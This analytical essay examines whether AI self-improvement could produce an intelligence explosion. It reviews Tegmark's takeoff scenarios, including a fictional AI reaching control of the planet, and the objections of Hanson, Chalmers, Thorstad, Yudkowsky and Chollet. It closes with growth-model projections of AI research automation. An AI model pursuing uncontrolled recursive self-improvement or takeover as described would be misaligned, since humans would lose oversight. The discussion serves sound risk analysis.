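The dramatic scenarios all have a fast takeoff, lasting days rather than decades, and end with a single power in control of the Earth. Well-known researchers disagree about whether either feature is likely, so Tegmark spends the rest of the chapter on alternatives.

In a slow takeoff, the key breakthroughs are small and far apart. Other companies have time to copy each one, so power is more likely to remain divided. Tegmark also lists no takeoff as a possibility, though he says little about what it would look like.

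Tegmark doesn't think a world of many powers must stay that way. Transport and communication have let people coordinate over larger and larger distances, and he thinks present technology could already support a stable world government, if people wanted one. But the speed of light limits how closely any central power could manage things. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back. A small AI that performs a billion operations a second would perform 100 million while it waited for a reply. A person who took about a tenth of a second over each thought would need nearly four months to have that many. Tegmark compares waiting for such replies to asking permission for trivial decisions by letter in the age of Columbus. Even a superintelligence that controlled the planet would have reason to leave many decisions to others.

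People might change along with the machines. They could become cyborgs, which combine a biological body with technology, or uploads, which are human minds running as software. Bostrom calls uploads whole brain emulations. Kurzweil expects tiny robots and other devices to replace the digestive system, the blood and the heart by the early 2030s, and the skeleton, skin and brain over the following two decades.

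Uploads could also set off an intelligence explosion. If a company could run a copy of a leading AI developer for much less than that developer's salary, it could greatly expand its research staff. Tegmark reports that only a minority of researchers expected uploads to come first, and he doubts they will. He suspects there are simpler ways to make a thinking machine than copying the brain, just as engineers built aeroplanes more than a century before they built a good mechanical bird. If ordinary AI research failed for centuries, uploads would become more likely to come first.

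### What would start the loop

Tegmark names two practical conditions for an explosion. The first is that improving the AI should mainly require new software, which a machine can write in seconds, minutes or hours. A process that needs new chips at every step could still be exponential, but it couldn't double every few hours.

The second condition is about cost. If the first human-level AI needed $1 million of rented computing power to do an hour of human-level work, it would make headlines, but nobody would use it to improve itself, because human programmers could do the same work far more cheaply. Tegmark imagines those programmers cutting the cost by a factor of ten at a time until it reaches $1 an hour. He doesn't say what they earn, so the $100 an hour in the table is an assumption.

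| Cost of an hour of machine work | Hours of work that $1 million buys | Machine compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 times the cost |
| $100,000 | 10 | 1,000 times the cost |
| $10,000 | 100 | 100 times the cost |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 times the cost |
| $100 | 10,000 | the same cost |
| $10 | 100,000 | a tenth of the cost |
| $1 | 1,000,000 | a hundredth of the cost |

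In the first four rows, human programmers bring the cost down. At $100 an hour, the company has no strong reason to prefer human or machine work. The loop starts somewhere below that, when machine work is so much cheaper that the company can lay off its programmers and spend the money on computing. At $10 an hour, the budget that used to pay for ten programmers pays for the equivalent of a hundred. This machine work lowers the cost further, so the same budget pays for still more of it. In Tegmark's account, the intelligence explosion has then begun.

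Human-level AI could therefore exist for years without an intelligence explosion if it remained too expensive to use for improving itself. Predicting the timing of an explosion would require forecasting both when human-level AI will arrive and how much it will cost to run.

Real companies probably wouldn't switch from people to machines at such a clear threshold. A company in a race might pay more for a machine than for a person if the machine finished the job sooner. AI can also take over some parts of research while people keep the rest. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. That falls between the top and bottom of Tegmark's table.

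Crossing the line doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Suppose the budget is fixed and each halving of the cost doubles the amount of work the company can buy. If each halving takes the same amount of work as the last, it arrives in half the time, and progress speeds up. If each takes twice as much work as the last, halvings arrive at a constant interval. If each takes three times as much, it takes 50% longer to arrive than the one before, and progress slows even though the machines keep getting cheaper.

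Tegmark thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that the effort going into AI will grow rapidly once AI passes human level, because the machine itself will then supply most of it. He is less sure about recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further progress. He notes that Bostrom gives reasons why it might rise and reasons why it might fall, and he thinks it safest to keep both possibilities open. His claim that a more capable machine improves faster depends on recalcitrance staying fairly constant. He is therefore confident about only one of the two factors that determine the speed of progress, which isn't enough to predict it. Bostrom is bolder mainly because he thinks recalcitrance could well be low around the time AI reaches human level.

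### Does the story need a single trick?

Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" means a sudden takeoff in which AI rapidly redesigns its own software. Hanson thinks the Omega story depends on an undiscovered general method that lets a computer improve its abstract intelligence, or "betterness", without practising most particular tasks. Once the computer in the story is intelligent enough, it can learn any skill quickly with modest data and hardware.

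Hanson replies that people don't learn this way. Students mostly learn specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying them elsewhere. They can struggle with an exam question only slightly different from one in a lecture a month earlier. If intelligence is mostly many separate skills, a machine that gets better at programming AI doesn't get much better at anything else, and someone still has to build the other skills one at a time. Technology has also tended to advance gradually, with leading teams only modestly ahead of the rest. The closest precedent Hanson can think of for a general trick is the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and our ancestors took roughly a million years to take over the world with it.

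Hanson's criticism is partly mistaken. He says that Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware, but Tegmark says the opposite. Prometheus also can't do everything at once. On Sunday morning its abilities are still rather narrow, and it has to watch hundreds of films before it can make a good one. Hanson also treats the fast takeoff as Tegmark's forecast, but Tegmark offers it as one scenario among several.

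The main objection still stands. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler designs for a thinking machine than the human brain, but he offers little support beyond the comparison with birds. Hanson is right that a team with a fast enough method could stay ahead of everyone else, and that this isn't evidence about whether such a method exists.

Later AI offers some support for each of them. In Sana's podcast interview *Max Tegmark*, from about the start of 2024, Tegmark observed that transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT, are "incredibly simple compared to the brain". A few years earlier, most of his colleagues had thought that something like ChatGPT was decades away. The developers told him they were shocked when their models could translate between English and Chinese or write Python code, because nobody had specifically taught them to. His group looked inside a language model and found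 that it had arranged the names of places into something like a map, although it had never been shown one. With a map, a model can work out whether one city lies west of another even if none of its training text compares the two.

This counts against the strong version of Hanson's view. One fairly simple design can learn a very wide range of skills, and some of what it learns carries over from one task to another, so engineers did not have to build each skill separately.

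But these models needed huge amounts of data and hardware. In Sana's interview, Tegmark also said that people need far fewer examples than large AI systems do. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* in July 2026, he attributed AI's fast progress to gigawatt data centres and training on everything ever written. A machine that needs so much data and power can't easily become an expert overnight in a field with little data. No single hidden team raced ahead either; the most recent safety report card from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, graded nine companies.

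So far, Tegmark looks more right about simplicity and Hanson about cost and competition, but neither result settles what happens when AI does the research. Tegmark expects today's transformers to look like the vacuum tubes of early computers, with better designs to come that need much less data and electricity. There is room for such improvement, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and a gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If AI could close even part of that gap with better software, existing chips could do far more than they do now. But we can't infer from the size of the gap how hard it is to close, a question Tegmark left open in 2017.

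### What Tegmark has said since

In the Sana interview, Tegmark gave his clearest later account of how AI self-improvement would begin. People have always used existing technology to build the next generation of it, and programmers already use AI to write code faster. He therefore called it a mistake to think that AI will suddenly start improving itself one day, "and boom, the singularity". He expects the number of people in the loop to shrink gradually, as it did in farming and car manufacturing. At some point there may be nobody left in it, and "then things will take off even faster". In this version, the world would have warning of the explosion, unlike in the Omega story.

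Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun made a similar point to Fortune in 2026, saying that researchers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He added that experiments in which AI trains and improves other AI have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

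By July 2026 Tegmark sounded much more certain about what would follow human-level AI. He told Democracy Now! that human-level AI doesn't exist yet. A paper he had co-written put GPT-4 27% of the way there and GPT-5 57%. But once AI is better than anyone at making AI, he said, each version of ChatGPT would build its successor "at a crazy rapid pace". He said AI might before long be as far above us as we are above mice or snails.

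That is a change of emphasis from the book, where he kept slow takeoff and no takeoff on the list; he mentioned neither in the interview. He didn't explain why he now expects progress to stay easy after AI passes human level, and rapid progress towards that level isn't enough to show that it will. But this was a short broadcast interview about a hacking incident, so the omission is weak evidence that he has deliberately retracted those scenarios. Anyone who cites Tegmark for the view that all speeds are equally open should still cite the book rather than what he says today.

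He has also begun campaigning against one of the possible futures he described. In a June 2025 interview, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025), he said that people are much closer to knowing how to build such systems than how to control them. That October, his institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. He now wants a red line against recursive self-improvement as well. He thinks a partial form of it is as old as technology, so the line presumably has to fall at what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where someone presses a button and comes back later to find that the AI has built its successor.

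Tegmark can take these scenarios seriously without thinking an explosion is the most likely outcome. In Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, recorded at MIT in 2026, he described thinking through what could go wrong as ordinary "safety engineering". NASA did it before sending people to the Moon, and nobody concluded that NASA expected the mission to fail. He gave the same reason in 2017 for starting with the most dramatic scenarios. Hanson had already questioned one of the usual examples, nuclear reactors, which Tegmark likes to cite as a success for precaution. Hanson thinks excessive precaution arguably killed nuclear power.

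Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a different problem when he debated Tegmark in *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?* (2025). Ball expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have largely solved mathematics and will be speeding up AI research, without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. He accepts that those dangers are possible but thinks them less probable than Tegmark does, and he fears that a ban would also stop much useful technology. Tegmark answered that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system is safe enough, as drug companies do with new drugs. The two men disagree less about whether AI will accelerate research than about how dangerous that would be and who should have to prove it.

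Tegmark still thinks, as he did in the book, that it is a mistake to ask what will happen as if people were bystanders, because the outcome depends on what they choose to build. That makes any single probability for an intelligence explosion hard to interpret. Suppose someone gives it a 60% chance if companies carry on as they are and a 10% chance if governments impose strict limits, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Their overall probability is 35%, even though they think an explosion is more likely than not without the limits.

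## Philosophical objections and the replies to them

Neither Bostrom nor Tegmark shows how hard it would be to improve an AI that has already passed human level. Philosophers, economists and AI theorists have argued about this for years, mostly about how much a slight improvement in an AI would improve its ability to design AI.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Anyone who rejects Good's conclusion should be able to say which step is wrong. To make that easier, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in three premises:

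1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Superintelligence here means a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the last step, but prefers the more cautious "within decades". His conclusion could therefore be true even if the takeoff is slow by Bostrom's measure.

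The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same, the gains continue indefinitely. The table uses made-up numbers to show what happens if the thesis is slightly false. The first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before.

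| Each gain as a share of the last | Generations until a thousandfold improvement | Limit of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 | none |
| 99% | 125 | about 17,000 times |
| 95% | never | about 7 times |
| 90% | never | about 2.7 times |

Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to stay nearly true, though not exactly true, for many generations. A shortfall of 1% per generation only delays the result, while one of 5% ends the process early.

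The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller gains can add up to a finite limit. Chalmers, in a 2012 reply to critics also titled *The Singularity*, answered that his definitions exclude this, because each generation must beat the last by at least some fixed amount. That fairly answers the mathematical point, but defenders of the argument must still show that machines can keep making gains of that size. Chalmers thought that denying proportionality might be the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

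Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rising by three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

Chalmers defends proportionality only briefly. He suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person may be small, yet it led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns last. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been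 more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers.

Both criticisms are right. The first leaves the proportionality thesis with little evidence. The second has a limited effect on the argument, because an explosion requires only skill at designing AI.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad attacks a strong hypothesis, that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, causing a fundamental break in human history. He grants that AI may approach human level. He also sets aside weaker claims about faster economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less, which requires a much shorter burst of growth than Thorstad's hypothesis does.

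**The burden of proof.** Sustained growth at the rates an intelligence explosion would require would be extraordinary, so Thorstad starts from a low probability and asks for strong evidence before raising it. He uses world population to show how a trend can mislead. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, but population growth has slowed instead.

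This reason concerns how confident anyone should be before looking at the details. It doesn't show that an explosion is impossible, or that one would be slow or limited. Suppose someone starts at 1% and then finds evidence ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The probability rises to about 9%, which is still low but could justify some precautions. Chan and colleagues' more modest claim also deserves a higher starting probability than thousandfold growth does.

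**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Research on drugs, crops and computer chips has followed this pattern. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change it, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. He does allow that part of the difficulty for people is having to master an ever larger stock of knowledge, which machines are good at doing.

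An explosion slows as ideas become harder to find, but it stops only if difficulty grows faster than research effort. Thorstad says that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles, but the table above shows that the outcome depends heavily on the size of the decline. He also acknowledges that AI could supply more and better research effort, and claims only that a fixed amount of effort will achieve less and less.

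**Bottlenecks.** A process can't run faster than its slowest necessary part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Building factories, mining materials and generating power all take time, and Thorstad doesn't expect anyone to make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

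He says in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but this arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck limits how fast progress can become. If half of AI research is waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, the pace of progress can at most double, which is too little to count as an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. If only a tenth is waiting, progress could still become ten times as fast, which would meet that definition.

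In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expects a capable AI to look for ways around such obstacles. It would put its effort where returns come soonest, which probably means improving software before building chip factories. A gain of 0.1% an hour, compounded hourly, would reach more than 6,000 times the starting level in a year. This argument is a good reason not to assume that today's slowest step will remain an obstacle, but it doesn't show that such hourly gains exist or would last a year.

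**Physical and resource limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips can overheat if engineers push more energy through them, and new chip plants cost billions. Thorstad concludes that any path to better AI will eventually meet limits like these. Chalmers agrees that an explosion has a cap, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near it.

Yudkowsky estimates how far the human brain is from the limits set by physics. Its signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation uses about a million times the theoretical minimum energy. He infers that physics would allow thought a million times as fast as ours, so a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. Physical limits may therefore be too distant to prevent an explosion. But money, electricity and factory capacity could run short much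 sooner, and they matter more to whether an explosion happens in practice.

**Computing grows faster than intelligence.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this much more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

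The size of the lag depends partly on the rating scale. A lead of 400 points in chess means odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ratings also depend on software. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and did 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3, which had better software, reached 3,202 with about a fifth as many.

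This is nevertheless Thorstad's most serious reason, because it could prevent an explosion altogether. Yudkowsky describes the extreme case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". If 1,000 units of effort yield only the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units of improvement, then adding those units to the effort raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Returns that are weak but better than this would slow the process without stopping it.

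### Thorstad's reply to Bostrom

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy improvement into three groups. The first group is plausible but proves little. An AI might well improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and it "has only taken us so far". The second group, which includes the possibility that only a single insight is missing, mostly restates the hope of an explosion. The third group rests on a misreading of Moore's law.

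Bostrom's example of the crossover treated the effort behind Moore's law as constant, though he conceded in an endnote that it had grown. According to Thorstad, each doubling of chip capacity took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that chips were getting harder to improve, and intelligence harder still, so Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

For chips alone, the correction weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than Thorstad thinks. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but recalcitrance, the effort per unit of improvement, fell more than 100,000-fold. If chips three million times as powerful could have done just 20 times as much research, that would have offset the 18-fold rise in effort.

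This calculation leaves out the years it takes to build factories, and it doesn't show whether the trend will continue. But it does show that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't by itself defeat Bostrom's model. Thorstad also needs his claim that intelligence, and with it the ability to do research, grows much more slowly than computing power.

Thorstad's conclusion has become more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but "undersupported" in the published abstract. The later word fits his argument better, because he shows that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't proved their case and gives reasons to expect slower growth, but doesn't show that an explosion is very unlikely. He still writes, however, that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

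### Hanson and Yudkowsky

A longer-running dispute is whether economic history can help predict what self-improving AI would do. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky that began on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and included a live debate in 2011. They disagreed mainly about whether one hand-built AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

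Hanson estimated from the record of earlier economic transitions that the next one would make the world economy double every week to every month, compared with roughly every 15 years now. He expected many firms and countries to share in that growth. People who cite Hanson against an intelligence explosion often rely on his argument against one that happens in a single place.

Hanson made the point with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. Yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its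 own tools. Hanson concluded that a few big insights aren't enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools sped up only a small part of the team's work, as a faster search engine would at Google. Engelbart could make it easier to edit a sentence, but he couldn't improve the part of the brain that thinks of one. An AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would improve how most of the work gets done. This is a real difference from UberTool, but how many improvements such an AI would find remains an open question.

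This dispute rests on a disagreement about method. Hanson wants to use ideas that economists have tested on many cases of growth. He counts dozens of factors that have affected growth over the last few million years, but only three sudden and lasting jumps in the overall growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He infers that one more factor, such as AI that can change its own design, is unlikely to cause another jump unless there is some special reason to expect one.

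Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In the 1970s, economists found that a familiar trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted when the US central bank changed its policy, because the trade-off had depended on the old policy. Similarly, every record of technological progress comes from a period when human brains did the research and stayed about the same. Moore's law describes how quickly engineers with such brains could improve chips, so there is little reason to expect the same pace from engineers who think a thousand times as fast.

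The critique is a good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation, but we can't use it to make a better forecast. Yudkowsky admits that his own approach gives only vague, qualitative predictions. He also makes the fair complaint that people who rely on precedents choose different ones. Kurzweil picks Moore's law, Hanson picks farming and industry, and others pick failed prophecies of a new world.

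#### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper replaces the analogies with a question about returns. He compares an AI to the first nuclear reactor, where the important number was *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to shut it down safely. It was slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve itself by editing software resembles the reactor without the delay, while one that has to wait for new chips resembles the Chicago reactor.

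To argue that *k* would be well above 1 for a self-improving AI, Yudkowsky turns to human evolution:

1. Natural selection is a slow and blind designer. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000.
2. It still didn't take longer and longer to improve the minds of our ancestors. On his figures, getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and getting from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million.
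3. Nor did it take exponentially more hardware. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.
4. Brains are expensive, using about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient brains would have shrunk. They grew, so each improvement must have made more brain worth having.
5. If a steady, blind process got such returns, a designer that becomes more intelligent as it goes should get faster ones.

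This is better evidence than Chalmers's remark about Turing, because it covers millions of years instead of one moment. It counts against the view that every small gain in intelligence needs an exponential increase in computing. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over the period, which would hide some diminishing returns. He thinks it couldn't hide much, because mutations with only tiny benefits would rarely have spread.

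Hanson instead explains the same history by arguing that the great human advantage was culture, which let people keep and share discoveries that previously were lost when their discoverers died. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it, so crossing that threshold could produce sudden success without a great leap in the design of the brain. If so, part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a one-off gain that AI can't repeat, since it already has access to human culture.

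The evidence also covers intelligence only up to human level, while the dispute is about what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky sees no reason for improvement to suddenly become harder at that point, and he lists many flaws in human reasoning that a better design could avoid. Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to build a car. Yudkowsky also concedes that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently, and that Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than we do. Difficult births may explain some of this, but diminishing returns could also explain it.

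#### Whether one project could pull ahead

Yudkowsky accepts that much depends on how easily improvements spread. China's economy has grown faster than Australia's partly because it could import knowledge that other countries had produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so they fell further behind. He expected AI projects to be more like separate species, with designs so different that one project's improvements would be of little use to another.

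Today's leading language models are mostly variations on the transformer, and companies have been quick to copy one another's methods, which favours Hanson's picture. But Hanson also had hopes for Cyc, a project that entered knowledge into a computer by hand, whereas Yudkowsky thought the ability to learn mattered more. Language models acquired far broader abilities than Cyc by learning from text, which favours Yudkowsky on this point.

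Protein folding is another awkward case for Yudkowsky. In his 2013 scenario, an AI predicts the shapes of proteins after a run of self-improvement, as a step toward building molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program built by people, largely solved that prediction problem in 2020, so this difficult scientific ability did not require a general takeoff.

None of this rules out a fast takeoff involving several companies. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his argument would still stand if the process took two years, and Hanson expected very rapid growth across the whole economy.

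### Chollet's objection

Yudkowsky treats intelligence mainly as a property of a mind, which the mind can use to improve itself. The AI researcher François Chollet rejected this starting point in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would not do well, and a gifted person who grew up without other people would not invent much. Most of what we call human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain alone can't produce an explosion, because its surroundings limit what it can do. He added that civilization as a whole already improves itself, and that its scientific progress looks roughly steady even though the effort going into it has grown enormously.

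Chalmers had already answered a similar objection from commentators who stressed embodiment and culture. He replied that if these are essential to intelligence, AI can have them too. Developers could give it a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or they could simulate the surroundings as well as the brain, which would take more computing power.

That answers the claim that AI must lack something people have, but it doesn't fully answer the point about speed. A society of AI systems could share discoveries almost instantly, but it might still have to wait for laboratory results, new chips or human customers. Chollet's objection is strongest against one isolated machine that thinks its way to superintelligence. It becomes another argument about bottlenecks when applied to thousands of connected AI researchers, and bottlenecks would slow or cap an explosion without ruling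 one out.

### Which disputes are empirical

Several of these disagreements are about measurable facts. Researchers can estimate how much extra effort each further improvement in AI takes, which bears on Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's fishing-pond analogy. They can find out how much of AI research has to wait for computing power or experiments. They can also measure how long rivals take to match a leading company's advance, which is the central issue in Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky about whether there would be a single winner.

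Other disagreements are partly about how to reason. No experiment can settle whether the Industrial Revolution or human evolution is the better precedent, or how low the starting probability should be. Yudkowsky proposed narrowing these disputes by having each side write down how it thinks returns behave and which historical observations would prove it wrong.

Such tests can measure returns only at today's level of AI, but a thousandfold improvement depends on returns at levels that no system has reached. Good measurements could therefore show that AI research is starting to accelerate without showing how long the acceleration will last.

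## What growth models say about a self-improving AI

AI progress accelerates if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Economists have long studied the same question about technology in general, and they have an equation for it. The equation shows which numbers determine the outcome and how sensitive the outcome is to each, but their values have to come from data.

### The standard model

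The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In words, technology improves faster when more people work on it, and more slowly when the remaining ideas are harder to find. Chan and colleagues use this version for AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is improving.
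- *E* is the amount of research labour, whether it comes from people or machines.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only about 40%, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

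This is Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, with *E*^λ as the optimization power and *A*^(β−1) as the recalcitrance. Thorstad's fishing pond, where each catch takes longer than the last, corresponds to a β above zero.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Chan and colleagues then suppose that AI does all the research and that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. This is easiest to see if better software reduces the computing power needed to run AI, because doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If better software instead reduces the computing power needed to train AI, the same chips produce a more capable system, not more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling *A* is still worth twice as many researchers in this case, but admit that this is questionable.

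Writing *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, turns the equation into

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* × *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal it stays the same, and if λ is smaller it falls. The returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, put this into a single number. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1 and fades below 1.

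During steady growth, the ratio *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is 1.4, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.6 times as good. With full automation, that software then supplies about 2.6 times the labour, more than the doubling that produced it. If *r* is 0.7, the same doubling yields only about 1.6 times the labour, so each round falls further short of the doubling the next one needs.

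Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of the research workforce. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison and found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts *r* above 1.

### Two projections

This equation lies behind Chan and colleagues' estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. They average the central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The calculation has four steps:

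1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. At 1.31 times the speed, the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. The authors round this up to nine.
4. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as doublings of training efficiency do now. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

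If those 17 months took AI from human level to superintelligence, that would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, where "fast" means minutes to days. The 17 months also begin at full automation, not today.

Lower returns give the opposite result. This example is not from their paper, but its *r* of 0.7 lies within one of the uncertainty ranges they report. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, so each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1.23⁹ − 1)/(1.23 − 1) ≈ 107 months, or nearly nine years.

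| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 24% shorter | the same | 23% longer |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| Nine doublings (512-fold improvement) | 17 months | 40.5 months | 107 months |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 19 months | 7.5 years | about 100 years |

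The more software has to improve, the more *r* matters. If superintelligence requires a 512-fold improvement over human-level AI, takeoff is moderate in all three columns. If it requires a millionfold improvement, takeoff in the last column is slow and lasts a century.

Nobody knows how much improvement an intelligence explosion would take. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) cite a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable than before.

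Progress could still be fast with an *r* below 1, because automation could also raise the starting speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models write) a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher a working day.

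The 17-month projection leaves out any jump in progress from this sudden growth in the workforce. If full automation immediately made progress ten times as fast, even the fading case would complete its nine doublings in less than 11 months. This would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, although progress would be slowing throughout.

However, the model can't reliably predict the size of the jump. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because added researchers duplicate some of each other's work. An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. If that relationship held at any scale, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software quality would double in about 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues don't claim this would happen. They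 warn that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

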